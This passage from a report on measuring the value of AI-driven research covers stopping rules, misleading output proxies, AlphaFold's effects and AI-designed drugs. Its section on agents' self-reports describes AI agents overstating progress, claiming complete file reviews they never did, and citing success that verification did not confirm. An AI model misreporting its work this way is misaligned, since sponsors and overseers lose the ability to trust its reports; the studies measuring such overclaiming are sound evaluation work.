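A sponsor can also set a milestone that outsiders can check. Before looking for new drug effects in hospital records, for example, an agent might have to detect the known effect of an established drug. If it can't do that by the agreed date, its failure to find new effects means little, and the sponsor can stop or change the method. In a case without such a rule, described by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of reconsidering the research design. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside AI reviewer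 that had recommended accepting early drafts.

A falling rate of confirmed results is another reason to stop, though it may mean that one approach is exhausted rather than the whole project. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent raised an image classifier's accuracy by 27 percentage points, and its first successful change contributed the most. By the last phase, only 12% of its ideas worked, and those added almost nothing. The rate had also dropped earlier, but it recovered when the agent was allowed to change more of the program.

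This signal is slow when successes are rare. At a constant hit rate of 5%, 40 attempts in a row have a 13% chance of all failing.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) went to the other extreme and told groups of agents not to stop. In a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programs. One person spending three days on each would need more than seven months to review them all. A sponsor could instead pause production whenever the unchecked work exceeds what reviewers can handle in a month.

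### An agent's account of its own progress

Stopping rules don't work if the sponsor relies on the agent to report its own progress. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, agents built software to find guaranteed limits on the answers to 289 standard optimization problems. Each limit came with a certificate that another program could check. The agents first reported success on 269 problems, or 93%. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the certificates passed. None of the 269 limits turned out to be false, and after repairs a new run certified 203. But a sponsor who read the first report would have thought the work was nearly finished.

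*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 test in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of these successes.

An agent may also misreport what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, including mathematical proofs, and compared their reports with logs of what they had opened. They used a lenient test, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

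Agents can mislead themselves as well as their sponsors. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from a contest to speed up language model training. Of the results that agents took for improvements, only 16% beat the run's previous best, yet later experiments built on 91%. A sponsor should count only results confirmed by a check that the agent doesn't control.

### Choosing experiments well

TasteVal, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how well people and models choose experiments. Oliver Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, which included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each person or model had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing an estimated 2.3 times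 as efficiently as the best human experts. It refused one task, and on the other seven its advantage was almost the same.

This kind of efficiency is closely related to the value of information. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that researchers who can predict an experiment's result don't need to run it, and can save their computing for experiments with uncertain results. The best human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When another model, Opus 5.0, had to think longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for canceling a run. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though this could be due to chance.

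The savings on computing were small. A full 40 hours cost $100 at the benchmark's price of $2.50 an hour, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Choosing experiments well would save far more when each one costs millions.

TasteVal's tasks also came with fast, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. It suggests AI could help the charity plan a series of quick laboratory tests, but provides little evidence about whether AI can choose the right disease mechanism to study.

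### What else the money could do

The opportunity cost of an attempt is the value of the best other use of the same resources. If suitable hospital records exist, the charity could spend its $50,000 on an analysis that settles one hypothesis. That analysis is worth about $900,000, before subtracting its cost, if the hypothesis has a 46% chance of being sound. A second batch of hypotheses would be a much worse purchase, even at half the price.

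Computing is sometimes scarcer than money. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 a month for subscriptions with usage limits, so writing up one result left less computing for finding the next. They roughly estimate that the writing used more tokens than the research. If a reviewer cost $500 a day, checking everything the agents produced would cost about $80,000, a hundred times the monthly subscription price.

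Comparisons with other good causes need care. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem used about 130 billion output tokens. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that this would cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars, and that the computing cost OpenAI about one million. Even one million dollars would pay for one of the charity's trials, but OpenAI was unlikely to spend it that way. Its realistic alternatives were other research, training a model, or selling the computing to customers.

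### When many failures are worth paying for

As with Scott Alexander's hypothesis box, a few valuable successes can justify many failures. In August 2026 a Claude model generated more than 600 initial ideas for attacking the Riemann hypothesis. It proved that more than 66% of the important zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous best of about 42%, though it didn't prove the hypothesis itself at that time. Most of the ideas could fail harmlessly, and Lean could check the final proof.

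Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces an advance worth $10 million, and each attempt costs $2,000 to run and check. An advance then costs $2 million on average, a fifth of what it is worth. But a buyer who can afford only 100 attempts has a 90% chance of getting nothing. Such a project suits a large funder, or several small ones that share the costs and results.

The check also has to be very reliable. If it passes 1% of wrong results, it will pass about ten of them for every real advance. If acting on each wrong result does $1 million of damage, the total damage cancels the benefit.

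The assumed value and hit rate are the hardest figures to test, because almost any project looks worthwhile if success would be worth billions. A sponsor can at least write both down before the first attempt. If the hit rate is one in 1,000, there is only a 5% chance that 3,000 attempts will all fail. After that many failures, the sponsor should doubt the assumed hit rate before paying for more attempts.

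## Why counts of output mislead

Genuine advances are rare and take time to confirm, so sponsors and managers usually track proxies they can count sooner, such as papers, citations, hours saved or lines of code. A proxy is useful only while it rises and falls with actual progress, and AI has weakened that correlation for most of the usual proxies.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In writing about audits of British universities in 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized a more general version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

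Suppose a laboratory needs two months to run an experiment and one month to write it up, so it publishes four papers a year. AI then cuts the writing time to almost nothing, and the laboratory runs six experiments a year and publishes six papers. The number of papers still equals the number of experiments. Then the university starts paying a bonus for each paper, and the laboratory splits the results of each experiment into three papers. It now publishes 18 papers a year, 4.5 times as many as at the start, but runs only 1.5 times as many experiments.

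Tao expects Goodhart's law to apply to mathematics, where the number of solved problems used to be a fair proxy for the field's other goals. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique, which other researchers took up, students learned, and textbooks eventually included. If an AI system solves the problem and nobody studies the solution, the count still goes up, but these other benefits may not follow.

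He gives a technical and an economic reason why AI is especially likely to separate the goals. Generative AI optimizes for output that appears satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what people meant to measure. The AI industry also profits from achievements that are easy to demonstrate, quote and score, and mathematicians have long used the same kinds of achievement as proxies.

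The technical reason has less force where a computer can check the property itself. An AI system can't pass Lean's check with a proof that only looks valid. But it can still prove many theorems that nobody wanted, as Aletheia did with 50 of its 63 correct answers to Erdős's problems. Formal checking therefore protects a count of correct proofs much better than a count of advances.

### Papers and citations

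Universities judge researchers largely by publications, grants and citations, which Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, calls "markers of production, not progress". Scientists who use AI do very well by these markers. The largest study of this, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

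Hao and colleagues trained a language model to detect from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts labeled a sample without seeing the model's answers, and the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed papers and false alarms. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI could expect to lead their first project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others.

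These gaps don't show how much AI helped. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, and because they publish more papers, they have more chances to be counted as AI users. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of at least one AI paper, and a scientist with five would have a 5% chance. AI users would look far more productive even if AI made no difference. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage. This makes it more likely that AI contributed, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

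They also measured the range of topics. A program converted each paper into 768 numbers that work like map coordinates, with papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how widely each batch spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. This suggests that their authors were working on the same popular topic without building on each other's results.

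The first of these figures compares the range of topics in AI papers with the range in other papers, and AI papers were under 1% of the total. Requarth takes it to mean that the range of topics under investigation is shrinking by nearly 5%, and the study's own summary uses similar words. But papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. The figure shows where scientists have used AI, and it would describe science as a whole only if AI papers replaced the others.

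Hao and colleagues favor the explanation that AI needs data, so scientists use it where data are already plentiful. This suggests that an AI tool that supplies missing data could have the opposite effect, as AlphaFold apparently has. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, provided structures for many proteins that had none. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known, but found no sign so far that early drug development had followed.

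Most of the AI in the *Nature* study also predates ChatGPT. The most common methods include data classification and image recognition. The results for generative AI are preliminary.

A count of papers is still a good measure of how much a field has to read and check, so growth in journal submissions matters. Citations show which results other researchers have noticed. If nobody has cited a result after ten years, researchers have probably not built on it, although a heavily cited result may only be fashionable.

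### Polished writing

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots and similar tools directly, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To learn how to recognize AI-assisted writing, they had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its wording with the originals. They then looked for the same pattern in later abstracts and counted an author as an AI user from their first matching manuscript.

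After that point, AI users posted more manuscripts than similar authors who had not started using AI. The increase was 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. It was largest, at 89%, for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names who worked at Asian institutions, and smallest, at 24%, for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests that much of the increase came from faster writing, since writing takes longer in a second language. Some of the extra papers may therefore report sound research that would otherwise not have been written up, in which case the higher count reflects a real benefit.

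Editors have long used good writing as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested one narrow aspect of writing, its complexity, which they measured by the length of sentences and words. As a proxy for a preprint's quality, they used whether a journal or conference had published it by June 2024. Complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in preprints written without AI but a lower chance in AI-assisted ones, which is the reversal that Achim cites. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, so it doesn't depend only on which papers had time to reach a journal.

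One possible reason, and the one the researchers give, is that AI lets authors make weak research look stronger. Another is that referees recognize AI prose and mark it down. Either way, an editor who favors complex prose will now often favor the wrong papers. Achim cites a 2025 study by Galdin and Silbert that found a similar problem in hiring, where generative AI made tailored job applications a weaker signal and employers became worse at identifying the stronger workers.

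The study is observational, and the researchers say they can't identify causes. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it misses text that authors have heavily edited and doesn't show which co-author used AI. The date of adoption is also a problem. An author who has a productive spring will post more manuscripts that the detector could flag, so "adoption" may partly mark the start of a busy period. The data end in June 2024, before models could carry out much of the research themselves.

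Authors who adopted AI cited more books, and the papers they cited were somewhat newer and slightly less famous. This complicates the worry about narrowing, because people can evidently read more widely with AI while their fields still concentrate on the same data.

### Hours saved

Time saved is a more appealing measure than papers, because an hour saved is a benefit even if nobody publishes anything. *AI in Science*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with records of about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The research team works mostly at Google, Google DeepMind and universities, including MIT. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day, and the average time saved was just under seven hours a week, most of which went back into research.

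The seven-hour average covers only scientists who reported saving time, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Checking AI output also takes up some of the time saved. In the same survey, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, and 89% spent more than a tenth. If the seven hours don't already allow for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it keeps a little over five.

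Saved hours also don't turn into discoveries at a fixed rate. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. While 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined how good the hypotheses were (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

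The quality of the AI's ideas could decide whether the time it saves helps at all. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month, tests them all, and finds that one is right. AI gives it five more ideas a month and saves enough time to test 11. If only 4% of the AI's ideas are right and the laboratory can't tell them from its own, each idea it tests now has an 8% chance of being right on average. Testing 11 gives 0.88 discoveries a month instead of one. The laboratory has 50% more ideas and runs 10% more tests, but makes 12% fewer discoveries. If the AI's ideas were as good as its own, it would make 10% more.

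About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. A safe project is likely to produce a paper, so this shift could raise the number of papers while lowering the chance of an important result.

In *Science at the Frontier*, a comparable study of OpenAI's users, company researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests. This fraction doesn't measure how often they checked answers, because they could also look an answer up or run a test. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast by people who had chosen to use AI.

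### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A survey of hours saved depends on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. In 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

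| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers took about 119 minutes with it and believed they had taken about 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even the low end is far from the time saving of about 20% that they believed they had made. Plausibly, waiting for an AI and correcting its code feels easier than writing the code, so programmers don't notice how much time has passed.

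The slowdown itself is out of date, because the trial used models from early 2025 and today's agents can finish tasks that would take a programmer a day or more. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though the confidence intervals for both estimates included zero.

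METR considered even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. As AI became more useful, some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which it would have saved the most time.

The trial shows that experienced people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. It does not show that the scientists in Codreanu's survey were wrong, or that any error was an overestimate. Reports of saved hours are still useful for finding out which tasks people are glad to hand over, and where checking uses up most of the time saved. To measure its real saving, a laboratory could copy METR's method on a small scale by tossing a coin to decide whether to allow AI on each routine task, then timing the tasks.

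### Code written by AI

Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). The counts are probably accurate, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, but it is hard to tell how much useful work they represent.

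The amount of code is a poor measure of what the code achieves. Counting lines would credit the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with more than 200 times as much work as the later, shorter version, which is more useful.

Faster coding also speeds up only part of a project. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time, and AI makes it 45 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 61% of its original time, making it about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

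In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is more informative than lines of code and closer to a measure of research, but it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and doesn't show how much faster the work went.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

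This is consistent with Anthropic's 90% figure. If an AI wrote every line of a change that a person proposed, corrected and approved, the change would count as AI-written by Anthropic's measure and as needing a person by the other company's.

The October report is harder to reconcile with what the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said soon afterwards. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have had later work in mind, since the company released four models in the seven weeks to November 18. Both accounts could also be true of the same period if AI's help kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. For the period it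 covers, the report is better evidence about speed because it compared the use of AI with a measured trend, though the company designed the index and chose what to publish.

The share of code that AI writes has other uses. It indicates how much code people have to review without having written it, and how badly a company would suffer if its model had a hidden fault or became unavailable. An investor or a regulator might want to know both.

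### A study that readers could not check

The measures so far count activity or effort. A count of inventions that reach the market sounds much closer to real value, and in November 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper that appeared to provide such a count. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the company developed 17% more new products based on those materials.

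The study had the design an economist would want, with random assignment, a large sample and results that extended to products. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor praised it. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it within weeks.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked how the tool worked and why he had never heard of a laboratory with such gains (Wall Street Journal, May 2025, *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student's AI Research Paper*). Acemoglu and Autor took the concerns to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv and from consideration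 at the journal where the student had submitted it. MIT did not disclose the review's findings, citing student privacy law and its own policies.

The public therefore doesn't know exactly what was wrong with the paper. Its withdrawal removes one piece of evidence that AI helps materials scientists, which leaves anyone who relied on the 44% figure where they were before November 2024. It doesn't show that AI fails to help.

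The paper was a credence good for its readers. They could check that the statistical methods suited the data it described, but not whether the data were real, because the paper didn't name the company and the data were confidential. Two leading economists found it convincing. Its citations, including those in policy essays, showed how many people wanted an answer to its question. The doubts came from someone who knew how materials laboratories work, which a reader trained in economics usually would not.

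One of the paper's main results concerned patents. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so anyone who knew the company's name could eventually have counted them. Still, companies often have good reasons to keep their data private, and much honest research relies on such data.

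## How to measure the benefit to society

The societal benefit of a result is the total improvement it causes in the lives of everyone it affects, minus the harms and costs. The relevant measure is the counterfactual benefit, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the AI's contribution. A high patent count can be a sign that a company's scientists are inventing more, but it isn't evidence that anyone outside the company is better off.

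Private profit is a poor guide to the benefit to society. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, has applied to sell a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib in the United States. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), some analysts think sales could reach $5 billion a year if regulators also approve it for other diseases. In a trial against Sotyktu, a rival pill, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. If patients switch from Sotyktu to zasocitinib at the same price, Takeda gains the revenue that its rival loses. Society gains only the better treatment, about 21 more people with completely clear skin for every 100 who switch.

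Research can also have scientific merit without benefiting society. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack advanced cryptography, but no software had to change because of it. Conversely, a cheap drug whose patent has expired can help thousands of patients without making anyone rich or teaching biologists anything new.

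### The parts of the measure

The expected benefit of a result combines five estimates, less harms and costs:

```
expected benefit = chance that it is right
                   × chance that people adopt it, if it is right
                   × yearly benefit once they do
                   × years by which the AI brought it forward
                   × the AI's share of the credit
                   − the AI's share of the harms and costs
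```

Suppose an AI system proposes treating a common disease with an existing drug. The hypothesis has a 20% chance of being right, and if it is right, there is a 50% chance that doctors will prescribe the drug widely, so the chance of both is 10%. The drug would help 20,000 patients. Health economists often measure such help in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. If each patient gains 0.1 QALYs every year and a QALY is worth $100,000, the yearly benefit would be $200 million.

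Without the AI, someone would have found this use for the drug two years later. The AI therefore adds two years of benefit, worth $400 million. A 10% chance of that is worth $40 million, and half the credit is $20 million.

Whether to divide the credit depends on the purpose. Suppose the discovery needed both the AI and a hospital's records, and would have come two years later if either had been missing. Each then has a counterfactual benefit of $40 million. Adding the two would count the same $40 million twice, which dividing the credit prevents. But a funder who already has the records and is deciding whether to run the AI should use the full $40 million, because society would lose that much without the run. How the credit is split is also a convention, since no measurement can show that the AI's share is 50% rather than 30%.

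Harms include the damage done if doctors act on a wrong hypothesis, and costs include trials and failed attempts. If harms and costs together average $6 million, the funder's net figure is $34 million and the AI's half is $17 million. Economists also discount benefits that arrive later. If the two years of benefit start ten years from now, a discount rate of 3% a year reduces the original $20 million to about $14 million, and a rate of 7% reduces it to less than $10 million.

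The table changes one estimate at a time, using invented ranges, and leaves out harms, costs and discounting.

| Estimate | Low | Middle | High | Resulting benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is right | 10% | 20% | 40% | $10 million to $40 million |
| Chance of adoption | 25% | 50% | 75% | $10 million to $30 million |
| Yearly benefit | $100 million | $200 million | $400 million | $10 million to $40 million |
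| Years brought forward | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | $1 million to $100 million |
| AI's share of the credit | 25% | 50% | 100% | $10 million to $40 million |

The number of years by which the research brought the idea forward is the least certain. A trial can show whether the drug works, prescriptions show whether doctors adopted it, and patients' records show how much it helped, but nothing that happens later will show when someone else would have had the idea. It might have been decades later, or only a month. For example, a team in Copenhagen already knew about the DNA repeats that Anthropic's agents reported.

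The two-year gain also depends on nothing later delaying the drug. If every suitable trial site is busy for the next two years, finding the hypothesis sooner doesn't get the drug to patients any sooner, because it has to wait for a site.

The charity can use the same method on a smaller scale. Its trustees valued a sound hypothesis at $2 million, which would be right if 100 patients each received a benefit worth $10,000 a year two years sooner than they otherwise would.

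### What would have happened anyway

Researchers usually estimate a counterfactual by using a comparison group. Suppose laboratories that adopt an AI tool go from 10 confirmed findings a year to 15, while similar laboratories without it go from 10 to 13. The tool's estimated effect is two findings a year rather than five, because the laboratories without it also gained three. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the tool, which is doubtful if the most ambitious laboratories adopted it first.

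Staggering access to a tool makes the groups being compared more alike. A funder who plans to give the tool to 60 laboratories can start 20 in January, 20 in July and 20 the following January, and compare those that have it with those still waiting. All 60 wanted the tool, so enthusiasm explains less of the difference in their results. But the comparison ends when the last group starts, usually too soon to see any effect on patients.

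If a lottery decides who gets access to AI, the groups with and without it initially differ only by chance. METR used this method when it randomly chose which tasks programmers could use AI for. The method works less well for important discoveries, because they are rare. If 1% of laboratories make a major advance each year and AI raises that to 2%, a one-year trial needs about 2,300 laboratories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Laboratories also read each other's papers, so a discovery in one group can help the other and hide part of the effect.

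A single result has no comparison group, so the best option is often to ask experts when someone else would have found it. Suppose they give a 50% chance that it would have been found six months later, a 30% chance of five years later and a 20% chance of 20 years later. The formula uses the average delay, which is 5.75 years, rather than the most likely delay of six months.

Experts may think a solution was obvious once they have seen it, so a funder could ask them to forecast, before the AI starts, when each of 100 open questions would be solved without AI. The AI would attempt only 50 of the questions, chosen at random. The funder could then use the other 50 to check how accurate the forecasts were, though this could take many years, and someone else might use AI on those questions in the meantime.

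The answer also depends on whether the experts imagine removing a single run or all AI. If one company had not run its model, another company's model might have found the same result within weeks. The run may therefore have brought the result forward by only weeks, even if AI as a whole brought it forward by years.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold has had more time than most AI systems to affect later research. Its second version became available in July 2021 and has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Multiplying that cost by the number of proteins gives $20 trillion, a meaningless estimate of the savings because nobody would have paid for most of those experiments.

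AlphaFold hasn't noticeably replaced the experiments that laboratories do pay for, either. Hill and Stein found that the rate at which laboratories determine structures has barely changed since 2021. Biologists often use a prediction as a starting point for interpreting an experiment, especially when the protein is unlike any they have already solved. Most of the benefit must therefore come from research that would not otherwise have happened.

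Hill and Stein looked for this research by comparing proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's release ("solved" proteins) with those that did not. Only about 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database were solved. AlphaFold gave biologists little new information about these, but a great deal about the rest. Basic research on the two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by an average of 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and the increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024.

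Papers on unsolved proteins can increase relative to papers on solved ones without any increase in the total. If biologists publish 1,000 papers a year, half on each group, moving 56 papers from solved to unsolved proteins raises the number on unsolved proteins by 25% relative to the number on solved ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists work on than that it increased how much they discover.

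The change of direction could be valuable in itself. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) studied 245,396 experimental structures in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. The share that involved novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. AlphaFold is a likely cause, because the change was concentrated in papers that cited it and in proteins for which it made high-confidence predictions, though the decline might have ended anyway.

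Sun and colleagues also show how a careless evaluation could lead to the wrong conclusion. Structures from papers that cited AlphaFold scored worse on a standard measure of quality, but the difference disappeared when the team compared experiments with equally precise starting data. Biologists had probably been using AlphaFold on harder proteins.

The largest estimated effects come from comparing users with non-users. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) matched researchers on factors including publication history, field and location. Those who built on AlphaFold submitted structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than other structural biologists. Some of this gap probably reflects who chose to use AlphaFold, since the field's total submissions barely changed, although they might have fallen without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge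 that users may have been more innovative or better funded. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* discloses that Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, supported the work.

The evidence is weaker for research closer to patients. Papers that built on AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but the study found no significant increase for individual researchers or laboratories. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the overall effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". Hill and Stein found no shift toward the newly predicted proteins in early drug research, but their data were noisy and left out experiments that companies never published. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) explains that biologists may first have to find out which of these proteins matter in disease.

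Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold. This is strong evidence that researchers have adopted it, but nobody can yet credibly estimate the yearly benefit to patients.

### Drugs designed with AI

Drug trials measure effects on patients directly. Phase I tests safety in a few dozen people, Phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred, and Phase III compares the drug with an alternative in up to about 3,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which its editors last checked on November 18, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

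A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs did unusually well in Phase I trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs (87.5%) succeeded in Phase I, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II, which is about normal for the industry. With ten drugs, the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

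More recent figures show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares programs at small drug companies over three years. Those that used AI had a Phase I success rate of 75%, well above that of similar programs without it. In Phase II, the two groups had about the same success rate. Too few programs had finished Phase III to compare. The sample was again small, and the largest group of AI programs designed molecules for targets biologists already knew, which may have been safer choices.

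Success in Phase I depends mainly on how the molecule behaves in the body. Success in Phase II also depends on whether acting on the chosen target changes the disease, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has not yet reduced the risk that it does not.

A higher Phase I success rate is worth less than it seems. In an essay for ProMarket, Santoro (2026) argues that AI has improved the cheap part of drug development. He puts the average cost of a trial at $4 million in Phase I, $13 million in Phase II and at least $20 million in Phase III. Suppose 40% of drugs succeed in Phase II and 60% in Phase III, with or without AI. If AI raises Phase I success from 50% to 87.5%, a drug's chance of passing all three phases rises from 12% to 21%. But each successful drug still takes an average of 4.2 Phase II trials and 1.7 Phase III trials. Only the number of Phase I trials falls,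 from 8.3 to 4.8. If a Phase III trial costs $20 million, the cost of trials per successful drug falls from about $121 million to $107 million, or 12%.

AI may help more by saving time. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, says it went from choosing a target to having a drug candidate in about 18 months, work that used to take four to six years. If the later stages took no longer than before, patients would benefit at least two and a half years sooner. But Roland reports that development times across the industry grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade.

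Individual drugs found with AI have had mixed results. Insilico's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, did well in a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients. An AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed to get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its leading AI-discovered program in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not last.

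The FDA plans to decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib, which could become the first approved AI-designed drug. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* credits AI with its design. But Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-designed. Raising AI's share of the credit from 10% to 100% would make AI's measured benefit ten times larger, even though the drug would help the same number of patients.

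### The attack on HAWK

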